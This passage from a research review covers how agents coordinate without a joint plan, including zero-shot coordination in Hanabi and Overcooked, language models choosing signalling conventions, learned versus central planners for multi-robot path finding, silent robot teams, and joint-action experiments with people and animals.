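Hu and colleagues prove that the starting assumption about past play determines the resulting policy. Designers who all start from random play will therefore produce compatible agents, apart from errors in training. In Hanabi, such agents scored 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play. They took "this is green" to mean only that the card was green, and they scored about three points less than agents with conventions did with their own partners.

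Repeating the procedure recovers most of those points. At the second level, an agent assumes that its partner's past actions came from a first-level player, who shares useful facts and avoids pointless moves. Each later level builds on the one below. The agents acquire conventions this way, but they acquire nearly the same ones in every run. By the fourth level, the agents scored 24.10 in self-play and 23.76 in cross-play. With an agent that imitated human players, they scored 16.76, compared with 8.55 for Other-Play.

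The method can't use conventions that partners form during a game, although people often adapt to each other by forming them. It also requires the players to take turns, as Bolander and colleagues' eager agents did. If two agents act at once, designers have to impose an order on their actions, and a different order may produce a different policy.

### A kitchen that tested something else

Much of the research on coordinating with people used Overcooked, the soup-making game from the audit of benchmarks. Agents trained on it by self-play often failed with new partners, and researchers usually blamed incompatible conventions. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) suspected that the agents failed simply because new partners led them into situations they had never practised.

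A variation on the cat-and-dog game illustrates the difference. Alice presses one of several buttons, each of which lights one of two bulbs. An odd-numbered bulb always means one animal and an even-numbered bulb the other, so Bob can tell the animal from the bulb without a convention. Self-play agents still failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned only the few bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob that trained with a random Alice succeeded with every partner.

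To test the idea in Overcooked, ten separately trained agents played with one another, and every tenth situation that arose was saved. Each agent then continued training with itself, starting from those situations. This process was repeated ten times during training. No two agents trained together, though the saved situations came from games with the partners they would later meet.

| Layout | Ordinary training: self-play / cross-play | With saved situations: self-play / cross-play |
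|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 259 / 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 277 / 276 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 |

Two layouts had never had the problem, and the extra practice nearly solved it in a third. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original game is a poor test of zero-shot coordination. Their figures support this for most of the gap, but differences of 44 and 71 points remained in the last two layouts. A method that raises scores in the original game may simply be giving agents more varied practice.

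In their new version, the second one in the audit, each cook sees only nearby cells, the recipe changes, and in some layouts only one cook can see which dish to make. That cook can signal by leaving an ingredient on a counter, which requires a convention, or give up some reward to press a button that displays the recipe. The table shows the results for the simpler of the two layouts with a button. It includes fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with a population of self-play agents saved at different stages of learning.

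| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 | −55 |
| Self-play with saved situations | 156 | −17 |
| Other-Play | 122 | 4 |
| Fictitious co-play | 64 | 46 |

Varied practice no longer comes close to solving the problem. Self-play agents invented codes that used ingredients as signals, and with a new partner they stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish. Fictitious co-play did best with new partners, but its agents scored less than half as much in self-play as ordinary self-play agents did. None of the four methods did well with new partners in all six new layouts.

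### Varied partners and varied surroundings

Fictitious co-play varies the partner and keeps the kitchen fixed. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) instead trained agents in self-play, with no other partners, and changed the surroundings in every game.

In one test, which is similar to the corridor problem, two agents must enter different goal squares. On a fixed grid, self-play agents learn something like "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails with partners from runs that learned the opposite. Fictitious co-play agents learn to respond to their partner, but fail if the goals move by a few squares. Agents that trained with random starting points and goals scored 0.931 with new partners on a grid they had never seen, where a perfectly responsive partner would score 0.955. A fixed rule like "red goes up" doesn't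 work when the goals keep moving, so this training probably pushes agents toward rules based on where the goals and the partner are.

Jha and colleagues built a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ different Overcooked kitchens. In games with people, agents trained in these varied kitchens outscored agents trained with varied partners, and people preferred working with them over any other agent tested.

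Training in varied surroundings does not always prepare agents for new partners. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, used a task with two goals in which both agents must go to the same one. Agents trained in varied surroundings but without varied partners coped with new goal positions but did worse with new partners. When the goal positions and partners were both new, these agents received about half as much reward as agents trained with varied surroundings and partners.

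Jha and colleagues had already tried this combination with standard networks, without good results. Zhang and colleagues added a task in which the agent predicts what the game will look like a moment later, which it can only do well by anticipating its partner's move. They tested the resulting agent with 73 people in two of the original Overcooked kitchens, neither of which it had trained in. It scored significantly higher with people than five earlier methods did, and participants rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating.

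These results are strong for partners who can see everything and have time to react. Both kitchens come from the version of the game that Gessler and colleagues criticised, so the study doesn't show whether broad training also helps when one partner must tell the other something.

### Cars that learned from each other

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) used self-play to train simulated road users in a system called Gigaflow, without recordings of human drivers or a joint plan for the traffic. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) gives their main result as more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, counting collisions and driving off the road. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) summarises related work by Cornelisse and Vinitsky, in which self-play across thousands of Waymo scenarios produced agents that reached their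 goals more than 99% of the time, with few collisions.

The 3 million kilometres are a self-play score, like SAD's 24 points in Hanabi. According to *SHRED* (2026), one policy controlled Gigaflow's cars, cyclists and pedestrians, which all moved according to the same physical model. Each had its own settings, so their behaviour varied. According to *TerraZero* (2026), the training used only synthetic maps. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes a project that aims at driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. The project followed Gigaflow's general approach but made major changes to the training, and its cars did not perform as well.

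On real roads, the main concern is again coordinating with unfamiliar partners. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only to maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. Some newer systems therefore use recorded human driving to keep agents' behaviour close to what other drivers expect.

Having the same software doesn't guarantee coordination either. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a video of two Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other go first. Yielding works well with human drivers, who usually take the chance to go, but two cars that both yield get stuck.

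### Language models as partners

Hayler and colleagues gave language models nine small coordination problems and told them they would be scored with separately developed partners. In one set-up, a model writes a program that specifies what both players, Alice and Bob, should do. The program is an explicit joint plan, made by one agent for the whole team. The researchers then pair Alice's part from one program with Bob's part from another.

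In the cat-and-dog game, where removing the wall guarantees 5, the programs scored:

| Model | Both parts from one program | Parts from two programs by the same model | Parts from programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |
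| Average | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 |

Nearly every program contained a good joint plan, but the plans were incompatible. Many relied on alphabetical order but applied it differently. Some paired "cat" with "on", while others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1 and paired "cat" with "off". A German description of the game could reverse the order of the animals, because *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

Pairs of programs by the same model did better on average than mixed pairs, but not reliably. Gemini chose the same code every time, so its programs could always work together, while two programs by Claude usually contradicted each other. The middle column is based on only three pairings per model, so its individual figures are rough. Across all nine problems, the average for same-model pairs was higher than for mixed pairs in six, the same in two and slightly lower in one.

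In the other set-up, a model receives one role and chooses its actions as the game goes on. GPT-5.2 averaged 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 when each played the cat-and-dog game with a copy of itself. Both models often failed with their own copies in seven of the nine problems. When Gemini played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob, Gemini recognised that any code would be arbitrary but still used "on" for cat. GPT-5.2 treated "dog" as the natural reading of "on".

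GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy. It removed the wall only 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise switched the light on regardless of which animal it saw, which gave Bob no information.

More capable models did not consistently do better. When Claude Opus 5 reasoned for longer, its rate of removing the wall rose from 0% to 74%, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it at most 11% of the time, far less often than the older GPT-5.2. In full Hanabi, Hayler and colleagues report scores above 24 points for the best specialised methods, above 20 for experienced people and around 15 for the strongest language-model agents, under more lenient scoring.

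The language models did have one advantage over ordinary learning agents. In one game, Alice can reveal a hidden fact only by taking a risky action, which leads to a better result if Bob understands the action. MAPPO and QMIX usually learn to do nothing in this game, but several language models found the better solution by reasoning about both players' moves together.

*For Your Eyes Only* (2026), which tested seven models on a word-signalling game, also found that mixed pairs did worse than same-model pairs. Its comparison can't show how much worse, because it used only word pairs on which the same-model teams had already succeeded.

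Members of a mixed team therefore need the same joint plan, or a shared way of choosing one. It isn't enough for each to make a sensible plan, even if they all understand the task. Hayler and colleagues added a short set of principles to every agent's instructions, telling it to avoid any signal or division of roles that could just as well be reversed. With these principles, all 16 combinations of four models earned exactly 5 in the cat-and-dog game when they chose their actions as they went. Among programs written by different models, the average rose from −0.5 to 4.5.

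The same caution can lower scores when partners have time to learn from each other. In a ten-round version of the game, always revealing the answer earns 50, and a working code can earn up to 100. Without the principles, Grok's copies averaged 96 and GPT-5.2's averaged 83, because they could establish a code and keep using it. With the principles, both averaged 50. Programs by different models averaged 25 without the principles and 36 with them, so the extra rounds did not make up for the lack of a shared convention.

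## Planners compared with teams that act without a joint plan

If one planner chooses every agent's actions, the agents can't end up with incompatible plans. But the planner needs every agent's position, and it has to do more computation as the team grows. The best measurements of these drawbacks come from robots that share a floor, because researchers have run central planners and learned policies on the same maps.

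### Finding paths for many robots

Multi-agent path finding is a simplified model of an automated warehouse in which each robot on a grid must get from its start cell to its own goal cell. At every step, a robot moves to one of the four neighbouring cells or waits. Two robots may not occupy the same cell at the same time or swap cells in a single step. Researchers usually score a solution by its sum of costs, the total number of steps the robots take to reach their goals and stay there.

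A computer can quickly find the shortest path for one robot, but several robots get in each other's way, and each extra robot multiplies the number of joint actions. *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Vyaltsev, Sagirova et al., 2026) notes that finding the best solution is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Planning centrally is still easier than solving a Dec-POMDP, in which each agent must act on its own partial observations, because a central planner has access to the full state.

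Conflict-Based Search, a standard planner that finds optimal solutions, avoids most of these combinations. It plans for each robot separately and compares alternatives only where paths collide. Suppose a corridor has five cells in a row, numbered 1 to 5, and a side cell next to cell 3. Robot A must get from cell 1 to cell 5, and robot B from cell 5 to cell 1. One line of the search goes like this:

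1. Alone, each robot needs four steps, for a total of 8. But both would be in cell 3 after two steps.
2. The planner splits the problem into two versions. In one, A may not be in cell 3 at that moment, and in the other, B may not. In the first version, A waits for a step, which raises the total to 9. The robots would now have to swap cells 2 and 3.
3. The planner splits this version again. If B may not make that move, B also needs an extra step, for a total of 10. Both robots would then be in cell 3 after three steps.
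4. After another split, B may not be in cell 3 at that time either. B's shortest remaining routes take six steps, and one of them goes into the side cell and out again. A passes while B is there, and the total is 11 with no collisions.

The planner always continues with the version that has the lowest total, so the first collision-free version it finds is optimal. (A could equally well step aside for B, and the planner picks one of the two.) But the number of versions can double with each collision, which makes the search slow on crowded maps.

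Faster planners don't guarantee the best solution. PIBT, for example, plans one step at a time. Robots choose their moves in order of priority, and PIBT revises any choice that leaves another robot with nowhere to go. LaCAM uses PIBT within a search over the positions of the whole team.

### Central planners against learned policies

*POGEMA* (Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests both kinds of team on the same maps. The central planners receive the full map and every robot's position and goal. The learned policies see other robots only within a small area, although most also have a map of the obstacles.

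The planner LaCAM did best by a wide margin. It solved all of the small puzzles for two to four robots, with an average sum of costs of 21. SCRIMP, the best learned method, lets robots exchange messages and solved 85% with an average of 78, while QMIX solved 35%. On city maps with 64 or more robots, QMIX and the other general-purpose learning methods solved no problems. LaCAM's running time also grew more slowly with team size than SCRIMP's did.

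Part of this gap comes from how well each method finds a route for a single robot, not from coordination. When one robot had to cross a large city map alone, LaCAM took 180 steps on average, SCRIMP 756 and QMIX 1,056.

The gap was smaller when each robot received a new goal as soon as it reached the last one, so one stuck robot no longer ruined the whole run. With 256 robots on city maps, a central planner called RHCR completed 5.13 goals per step, while Follower, a learned method in which robots don't exchange messages, completed 4.81. But this time the planner's running time grew faster than that of the other methods, because RHCR has to find collision-free paths for several steps ahead.

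On the small puzzles, where robots have to make way for each other, RHCR completed 0.54 goals per step, MATS-LP 0.39 and Follower 0.32. The robots in MATS-LP exchange no messages, but each one searches through possible futures and simulates the robots it can see. This individual planning made MATS-LP the slowest method in the comparison.

### Policies that imitate a planner

Newer learned policies do much better, largely because they copy a central planner. MAPF-GPT learned from about a billion examples of what a robot observed and the move the planner chose for it. Its robots exchange no messages. Vyaltsev and colleagues added messages in LC-MAPF, where each robot sees the 11 by 11 cells around it and knows how far those cells are from its goal. Before every move, it exchanges four rounds of messages with up to 12 nearby robots. Nobody specifies what the messages mean, and the network learns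 to use them while learning to copy the planner.

In the main comparison, LC-MAPF solved at least as many tasks as MAPF-GPT on every type of map, with a network less than a twentieth of the size. In mazes, LC-MAPF's median sum of costs was 30% above that of LaCAM\*, a version of LaCAM that keeps improving its solutions. MAPF-GPT's was 24% above, but it solved fewer of the mazes.

Messages mattered more when there were more robots. With 8 robots in a maze, LC-MAPF solved 96% of tasks even without messages. With 64 robots, it solved 6% without messages, 58% when each robot received messages from its three nearest neighbours, and 87% when each received them from up to 12. The network had learned to rely on messages, so a policy trained without them would probably do better than 6%.

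The time per robot rose only slightly as teams grew. A step took about 0.12 seconds with 1,000 robots and 0.65 seconds with 5,000. Obstacles were a bigger problem than team size. When they covered 20% of the map, all the robots in a team of 5,000 arrived within 559 steps. At 30%, a team of 1,000 all arrived within 532 steps, but some robots in a team of 2,000 had still not arrived after 2,048 steps.

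These policies choose actions without a central planner, but a real team may still need some central support. When Vyaltsev and colleagues ran LC-MAPF on three small physical robots, a central system shared all the robots' positions. The robots also had to wait at every step until all of them faced the right way.

### When either robot could go first

The corridor shows a weakness in this kind of imitation. After one step, A and B stand on either side of cell 3, and either could go first. A policy trained on both solutions correctly learns that each robot goes half the time. If the robots then choose independently, half the time they both go or both wait.

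In *Decentralized Master-Mind*, Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues (2026) trained LC-MAPF and two other message-passing methods on a corridor like this one, and about half of the robots' joint choices failed. The messages didn't help because each robot still made its random choice after the last message.

In the paper's own method, DMM, each robot makes a random tentative choice and sends it to its neighbours. The robots then revise their choices over several rounds. The random start breaks the tie, and the later rounds make the choices compatible. The joint choices worked 94.8% of the time with four rounds and 99.9% with twelve. The robots therefore plan jointly by agreement, but only for the next step and only with their neighbours.

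DMM also did better on the POGEMA maps, where no central program corrected its moves. With 256 robots on city maps, it solved 92% of tasks, compared with 80% for LC-MAPF. On the tasks it solved, its median sum of costs was 1% to 10% higher than that of LaCAM\*, depending on the map type.

The same study then compared DMM with leading planners on 1,600 larger tasks, which involved between 32 and 8,000 robots.

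| Method | How it works | Tasks solved | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMM, larger network | Learned policy | 1,598 | 8.3 |
| DMM, smaller network | Learned policy | 1,593 | 2.3 |
| HMAGAT | Learned policy | 1,576 | 48.1 |
| LG-LaCAM | Central planner | 1,569 | 5.6 |
| LaGAT | Central planner with a learned policy | 1,543 | 2.9 |
| MAPF-LNS2 | Central planner | 1,411 | 8.4 |

The larger DMM network's solutions had costs averaging 1.8% above the lowest that any of the six methods found. LG-LaCAM usually came just as close, but long detours in mazes and narrow corridors raised its average to 21% above the lowest cost.

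In these tests, the planners lost to a central one-step planner that worked from learned suggestions, so the results don't show that teams without a planner have overtaken planners. All three learned policies passed their proposed moves to a central program based on PIBT, which knew every robot's position and replaced moves that would collide. *Judgelight* (2026) points out that such step-by-step corrections don't distinguish a robot making progress from one moving back and forth. DMM therefore had a second central program, which blocked moves that would return the whole team to an earlier arrangement.

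The running times are not directly comparable either. The planners could use up to 600 seconds per task, while the learned policies could take up to 5,000 steps, however long those took. The larger DMM network also took about 330 GPU-hours to train, using examples from a central planner. That training can be worthwhile for a warehouse that solves thousands of similar tasks, but someone with a single task would do better to run the planner.

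Vyaltsev and colleagues also ran the smaller DMM network with 1,048,576 robots in each of four mazes. Every robot reached its goal, and runs averaged 4.3 hours on four graphics processors. PIBT alone, with each robot preferring its shortest path, took less than a third of the time per step, but 11% of the robots had not reached their goals by the step limit. Both teams used the same central collision rule, so the difference came from the learned suggestions.

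### Telling a partner the plan

Robots can also share their individual plans without anyone planning for the team. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh, 2025) tested this with two robots and two goals at random positions on a grid. Each robot saw only what was within two cells of it. The pair succeeded if they stood on different goals at the same time within 200 steps.

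In one version, each robot sent a single bit at every step, and the pair had to learn what to use it for. In the other, each robot used its own policy and a learned model of the task to predict its next three moves. A second network compressed these predictions into a message of eight symbols, each with eight possible values. The robot used the predictions only to inform its partner, not to choose its own action.

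| Grid | No messages | Learned bit | Message about imagined moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 | 0.0% | 30.8% | 99.9% |
| 15 by 15 | 0.0% | 12.2% | 96.5% |

The gap between plan messages and learned messages grew from 69 to 84 percentage points on the larger grid. Hill and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the plan messages, which makes it easier to learn what to send. But the messages also differed greatly in size, with two possible learned messages and almost 17 million possible plan messages. Making the learned messages longer did not show whether structure or size explained the gap, because pairs with more than three possible messages per step never reached a 1% success rate.

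The success rate of zero for robots without messages is also suspicious, because two robots moving at random on the smaller grid would occupy both goals at some point in roughly 3% of attempts. The result suggests that the training failed, so it does not show that the task requires messages.

The experiment was small, with two robots and a free online computing service. It gives some reason to build messages around intended actions when agents have little time to learn a code. It is weaker evidence about larger teams, in which each robot would have to consider many plans at once.

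### Robots that exchange no messages

Some teams plan a great deal without exchanging messages. *Higher Order Reasoning for Collaborative Communicationless Mobile Robot Operations* (Reasoner and Bezzo, 2026) describes robots that search an area for a task that needs all of them. A robot that finds the task can wait there or fetch a teammate. To decide, it simulates where the others have probably gone and how soon each would find the task on its own.

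A robot that knows where the task is can't tell its teammates, but it can use a rule that all the robots share. Any robot that unexpectedly meets another turns away and searches in the opposite direction. The informed robot therefore approaches a teammate from the side opposite the task, so that the teammate turns away and heads towards the task.

A robot that arrives later works out who probably found the task before it, when they found it, and what they would have done next. In one simulation, the green robot fetched the red robot, then went to fetch the orange one. The red robot found the task, inferred that green would fetch orange, and fetched the blue robot. The team finished in 529 seconds, 333 seconds sooner than robots that predicted each other's positions to spread out their search but did not reason about each other's beliefs. The robots also keep track of where their teammates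 expect them to be, and return there after going around an obstacle.

This is epistemic planning in practice, and it requires a lot of computation from each robot. Across 600 simulated trials with teams of two to four, the method was at least as fast as the simpler one in 93%. Where fetching helped, it saved 169 seconds on average, or 21%. In a laboratory run with three robots, the time fell from 199 to 115 seconds. Reasoner and Bezzo did not test a team with radios, in which the first robot to find the location could have announced it immediately. The method also requires the robots to share a design, because each one predicts its teammates' choices by assuming they reason as it does.

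Other silent teams do almost no planning while they act. *Communications-free Collective Intelligence Via Allocentric Belief* (Mehlman, Mulchandani et al., 2026) studies agents that can observe only one thing at a time. In one task, they herd a fleeing animal towards a target. The animal runs from all of them, so its movements reveal roughly where the whole team is. Every agent watches the animal and feeds its observations to its own copy of the same network, which estimates the other agents' positions. The agents therefore have nearly the same picture of the team without communicating. Each agent then uses this picture to choose its actions, following a policy learned from a central controller.

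Mehlman and colleagues compared these agents with others that chose for themselves what to look at and used a model to predict the rest.

| Task | All watch the same outsider | Each chooses what to watch | Each sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herding an animal | 92% | 13% | 100% |
| Keeping a football from a defender | 37% | 0% | 67% |
| Blocking a hostile drone | 75% | 10% | 99% |
| Containing a fire | 71% | 49% | 99% |
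| Sharing a scarce resource in a market | 98% | 38% | 98% |

The agents in the middle column predicted their teammates' moves as if the teammates followed the central controller exactly, but the teammates followed a learned imitation of it. This mismatch may have worsened the agents' results.

Watching the outsider revealed the team's average position much better than the differences between its members, but this information was often sufficient. In herding with 40 agents and a market with 60, the network estimated only a few summary figures for the whole team, such as its centre and shape. These teams succeeded almost as often as teams whose members saw everything.

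In football, the defender reacts mainly to the ball, which may be why watching the defender revealed less about the players. In every task, the outsider also followed a rule that did not change after training. If an opponent learned to move in misleading ways, it could deceive every agent at once, because they all draw the same conclusions from what it does.

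## Experiments on people and animals acting together

The robots that cooperated without radios could do so because somebody had given them the same design or trained them for the task. People often coordinate with strangers, sometimes even when trying not to.

### Common rhythms and shared tasks

*Psychological Research on Joint Action* (Knoblich, Butterfill and Sebanz, 2011) distinguishes two kinds of coordination between people. In planned coordination, a person has in mind the outcome the group is trying to bring about and their own part in it. In emergent coordination, people act alike because they respond in the same way to what they perceive, even without a plan or common knowledge. When a bus arrives, for example, everyone at the stop moves towards the kerb.

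"Planned" has a weaker meaning here than in the theories of joint intentions and SharedPlans. Someone who knows what the group is trying to do and carries out their own part is planning in this sense, even if the team hasn't worked out its actions together. "Emergent" has a narrower meaning than it does for robots, and mainly covers people who do similar things or move in time with each other.

Psychologists have studied in great detail one form of emergent coordination, entrainment, which is the tendency to fall into a common rhythm. In a 1997 experiment by Schmidt and O'Brien, two people sat side by side and each swung a pendulum at a comfortable speed while looking straight ahead. They then had to watch each other's pendulum while keeping to their own speed. They couldn't help drifting into step, so that the pendulums turned at the same moments, swinging either together or in opposite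 directions. People in rocking chairs also fell into step, even when the chairs had different natural speeds.

Entrainment may help people act together afterwards. In one experiment, pairs who had rocked side by side were better at steering a ball through a labyrinth than pairs who had rocked back to back. But they had also become better at judging the speed of a hidden object on their own, so sharper perception may explain their advantage in the labyrinth.

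Planned coordination often relies on shared task representations, in which people keep track of their partner's task as well as their own. Sebanz, Knoblich and Prinz demonstrated this in 2003 with pictures of a pointing finger wearing a red or green ring. One person pressed a button for red rings, and a neighbour pressed another for green ones. Neither needed to pay attention to the other or to the direction of the finger. Yet people responded more slowly when the finger pointed at their neighbour, just as one person in charge of both buttons is slower when the finger points towards the wrong button. The effect disappeared when the neighbour sat beside them without responding to the pictures.

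The neighbour might simply be a landmark that makes people think of their own button as "the left one". In a related experiment, the effect vanished when the two people sat out of each other's reach, which fits this explanation. But a landmark can't explain why the effect also appeared when people believed that someone in another room was responding to the other colour, and not when they believed that a computer was.

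Knoblich and colleagues argue that most joint actions need both planned and emergent coordination, because planning alone doesn't get people to act at the right moment and emergent coordination alone doesn't let them divide up a task. One of the experiments they review suggests that people can divide a task with very little planning if they can see what their partner is doing. Pairs in separate rooms searched a screen for a letter O among many Qs, and a cursor showed each person where the other was looking. They did much better than people searching alone, and did best when they were not allowed to talk. The experimenters had given them a shared goal, but they could divide the screen between them as they searched.

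### The least a person needs to know

In *A Minimal Architecture for Joint Action* (2010), Vesper, Butterfill and colleagues ask how little a person must have in mind to act jointly. Suppose two people lift a picnic basket into a car, each holding one handle. On the minimal view, each needs to represent only the goal (the basket in the car), their own task (raising one handle) and the fact that this task won't achieve the goal by itself. Vesper and colleagues summarise this as "ME + X", where X can be another person or some other force. Neither lifter has to represent the other's task, or even think of the other as having intentions. The minimal view therefore requires far less than Bratman's account, in which the partners have interlocking intentions.

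Chimpanzees may coordinate without a joint plan. In one experiment, they could reach food only if two of them pulled opposite ends of a rope at about the same time. They succeeded, and even chose the more useful of their possible partners. But a chimpanzee could succeed by waiting to pull until the rope tightened, which happened when its partner began to pull. Choosing a good partner takes some knowledge of who is helpful, but doesn't require keeping track of what the partner is doing.

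The rope and the basket let each partner feel what the other is doing. Without such a link, people need to know more to coordinate. Vesper, Abramova and colleagues (2017), in *Joint Action*, describe an experiment in which two people had to jump forward different distances and land at the same time. They couldn't see or hear each other, but each knew how far the other had to jump, which was enough to predict their partner's timing and adjust their own. People can also make themselves easier to predict, for instance by exaggerating their movements or keeping their timing regular.

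### When it helps to think about the pair

*Progress in Joint-Action Research* (Sebanz and Knoblich, 2021) reports that people preparing to act together represent each other's tasks and how those tasks are related. *Representing relations between individual contributions* (Friebe, Sebanz and Knoblich, 2026) tests whether people always use this relation or only when it helps them.

In the first of three experiments, 12 pairs sat side by side at separate screens. Each person had to turn a black-and-white block left or right so that the two blocks together formed a given pattern. Before the pattern appeared, they saw two hints. The first was an equals sign if their moves would have to match, a crossed-out equals sign if their moves would have to differ, or a circle, which gave no information. The second showed a person their own move, their partner's move or nothing useful.

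Friebe and colleagues divided each person's average response time by the proportion of correct responses, so lower scores are better. The scores, in milliseconds, were:

| What the person knew about the moves | With the relation | Without the relation |
|---|---|---|
| Their own move | 367 | 366 |
| Their partner's move | 486 | 596 |
| Neither | 611 | 640 |

Knowing whether the two moves would be the same or different helped most when people knew their partner's move. If you know that your partner will turn left and that the moves are different, you can prepare to turn right before the pattern appears. People who already knew their own move gained nothing from this information. Those who knew neither move gained a little, perhaps because it reduced the possible patterns from four to two.

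In the second experiment, the hints about individual moves were in some cases wrong a quarter of the time. Knowing the relation still improved scores slightly in those cases, but the improvement was no longer largest when people saw their partner's move. In the third, knowing the relation helped whether people learned it before or after the hint about their partner.

Friebe and colleagues conclude that people plan at the level of the pair only when this helps them prepare their own move. They consider a simpler explanation, that people read the crossed-out equals sign as "do the opposite of what you see next" without thinking about their partner, but argue that it can't explain why the relation helped people who knew neither move. However, that gain was small, and someone working alone might also recognise a pattern faster if only two were possible.

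Each experiment had only 24 participants. Friebe and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 52 to detect medium-sized interactions between the hints reliably, so they may have missed some effects. Their participants also didn't have to act at the same moment. In an earlier study, pairs formed hand shapes in synchrony, and knowing how the shapes were related helped them even when they already had some information about their own action. Planning for the pair may matter more when partners have to synchronize their actions.

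A joint goal might also help people resist imitating each other. People tend to copy the movements they see, which makes it harder for partners to do different things. In one earlier experiment, a partner's mismatched movements stopped interfering when people were told they were creating a melody together. Marschner, Knoblich and Dignath asked in *Do Individual and Joint Action Goals Modulate Imitative Response Tendencies?* (2026) whether joint goals have this effect more generally.

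One study tested 192 people online. On each turn, a virtual partner picked the higher or the lower of two playing cards. The participant then chose between the cards one above and one below the partner's card. Some participants had to match the partner's choice, picking their higher card when the partner picked the higher one, and others had to do the opposite. Two further groups had to build rising or falling sequences with the partner. The correct cards were the same as for matching or mismatching, but these instructions described the task as something the two were doing together.

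People whose choices matched the partner's took 1,008 milliseconds on average, while people who had to do the opposite took 1,156. Marschner and colleagues found no evidence that the joint instructions changed this gap. They repeated the experiment with 188 people, using lines of different heights instead of cards. The averages were 803 and 942 milliseconds, and again the joint instructions did not measurably reduce the gap.

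The virtual partner never adapted to the participants, which may have made it hard for them to feel that they were working together with it. People who had to build sequences may also have switched to the simpler rule of matching or mismatching. All the groups had to base their choice on the partner's, so the experiment didn't compare people who considered their partner with people who didn't. It does show that telling people they have a joint goal isn't always enough to change how they respond. Together with the results of Friebe and colleagues, this suggests that people avoid the effort of planning for the pair when a simpler rule is enough.

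### Herding

People can also find a way of working together that nobody has described to them. *Hopf Bifurcations in Complex Multiagent Activity* describes herding experiments by Nalepka and colleagues in which two people stood on opposite sides of a game field, each controlling a herder with a handheld sensor or a touch-screen pen. Three to seven targets drifted at random but fled from any herder that came close. The pair had to drive all the targets into a red circle and keep them there.

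Pairs typically began by splitting the field in half. Each person brought back the target on their side that was farthest from the circle, then moved on to the next. This can work with a few targets, but with more, others drift away while a herder fetches one. *Task dynamics define the contextual emergence of human corralling behaviors* reports that most pairs who used only this method failed to contain the herd when the number of targets rose, for example from three to seven.

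Some participants discovered a better method, which *Human-inspired strategies for controlling swarm systems* calls coupled oscillatory containment. Instead of chasing one target at a time, they moved rhythmically back and forth between several, driving them towards the circle. Once the herd was inside, they and their partners kept moving back and forth around it. The rhythm resembles entrainment, but here it achieves the pair's goal instead of just accompanying their actions.

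Only some of the participants found this pattern, so people who watch and respond to each other don't reliably arrive at the best solution. The others may have faced the same problem as the robots that kept collecting boxes while a valuable crate was waiting. A person who begins to swing around the herd stops fetching strays, and may do worse until their partner joins in. People who discover the pattern during play can then continue it on purpose, so intentions may still help to sustain it.

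### Artificial hunters

Lions and chimpanzees sometimes divide roles when they hunt, with some chasing the prey and others blocking its escape. Birds, reptiles and fish, which have smaller brains, also hunt this way, although biologists have often taken it as a sign of advanced thinking, such as working out what other animals know or want. *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* (Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues, 2024) tested whether simple learning could produce such a division of roles.

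In each simulated round, one, two or three predators chased one prey in a square arena for up to 30 seconds. Each agent received the positions and velocities of all the agents and learned by trial and error over a million rounds. Unlike the StarCraft agents, the predators learned independently and didn't share a network. In some versions, every predator earned a reward when any of them caught the prey, while in others only the predator that made the catch did.

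Predators that were at least as fast as the prey almost always caught it alone, so they had little reason to cooperate. Tsutsui and colleagues therefore concentrated on predators that could accelerate at only 80% of the prey's rate. A single slow predator rarely caught the prey, but larger groups caught it much more often.

Several predators would succeed more often than one even if they ignored each other. If one predator succeeds with probability *H*, then *n* independent predators succeed with probability 1 − (1 − *H*)ⁿ. With *H* at 10%, two would succeed 19% of the time and three about 27%. The trained groups succeeded much more often than this formula predicts from their success rate when hunting alone, except for pairs in which each predator was rewarded only for its own catches.

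Pairs of predators that shared the reward divided the work. Tsutsui and colleagues measured this by correlating where each predator spent its time with where the prey did. Without sharing, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.78, because both predators chased the prey. With sharing, they were 0.65 and 0.01, because one predator chased while the other stayed in a few places and blocked the prey's path. Groups of three did about as well whether or not they shared rewards. Even predators that were rewarded only for their own catches sometimes cut off the prey, using the arena's edges and the other predators' pursuit.

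To see what the predators had learned, Tsutsui and colleagues examined the last layers of their networks. In pairs that shared rewards, activity patterns varied with each predator's distance from the prey. The networks did not receive the other predator's distance as an input, so they had learned to work it out. Tsutsui and colleagues then wrote a pair of simple programs based on these distances. A predator chased if it was closer to the prey than its partner was. Otherwise, one program cut corners or approached the prey, while the other waited in ambush near the top or bottom of the arena. These programs reproduced much of the trained pair's behaviour. They resemble the corridor rule "drive to the nearer end, unless the other robot is closer to it", with a built-in difference between the predators to settle who does what.

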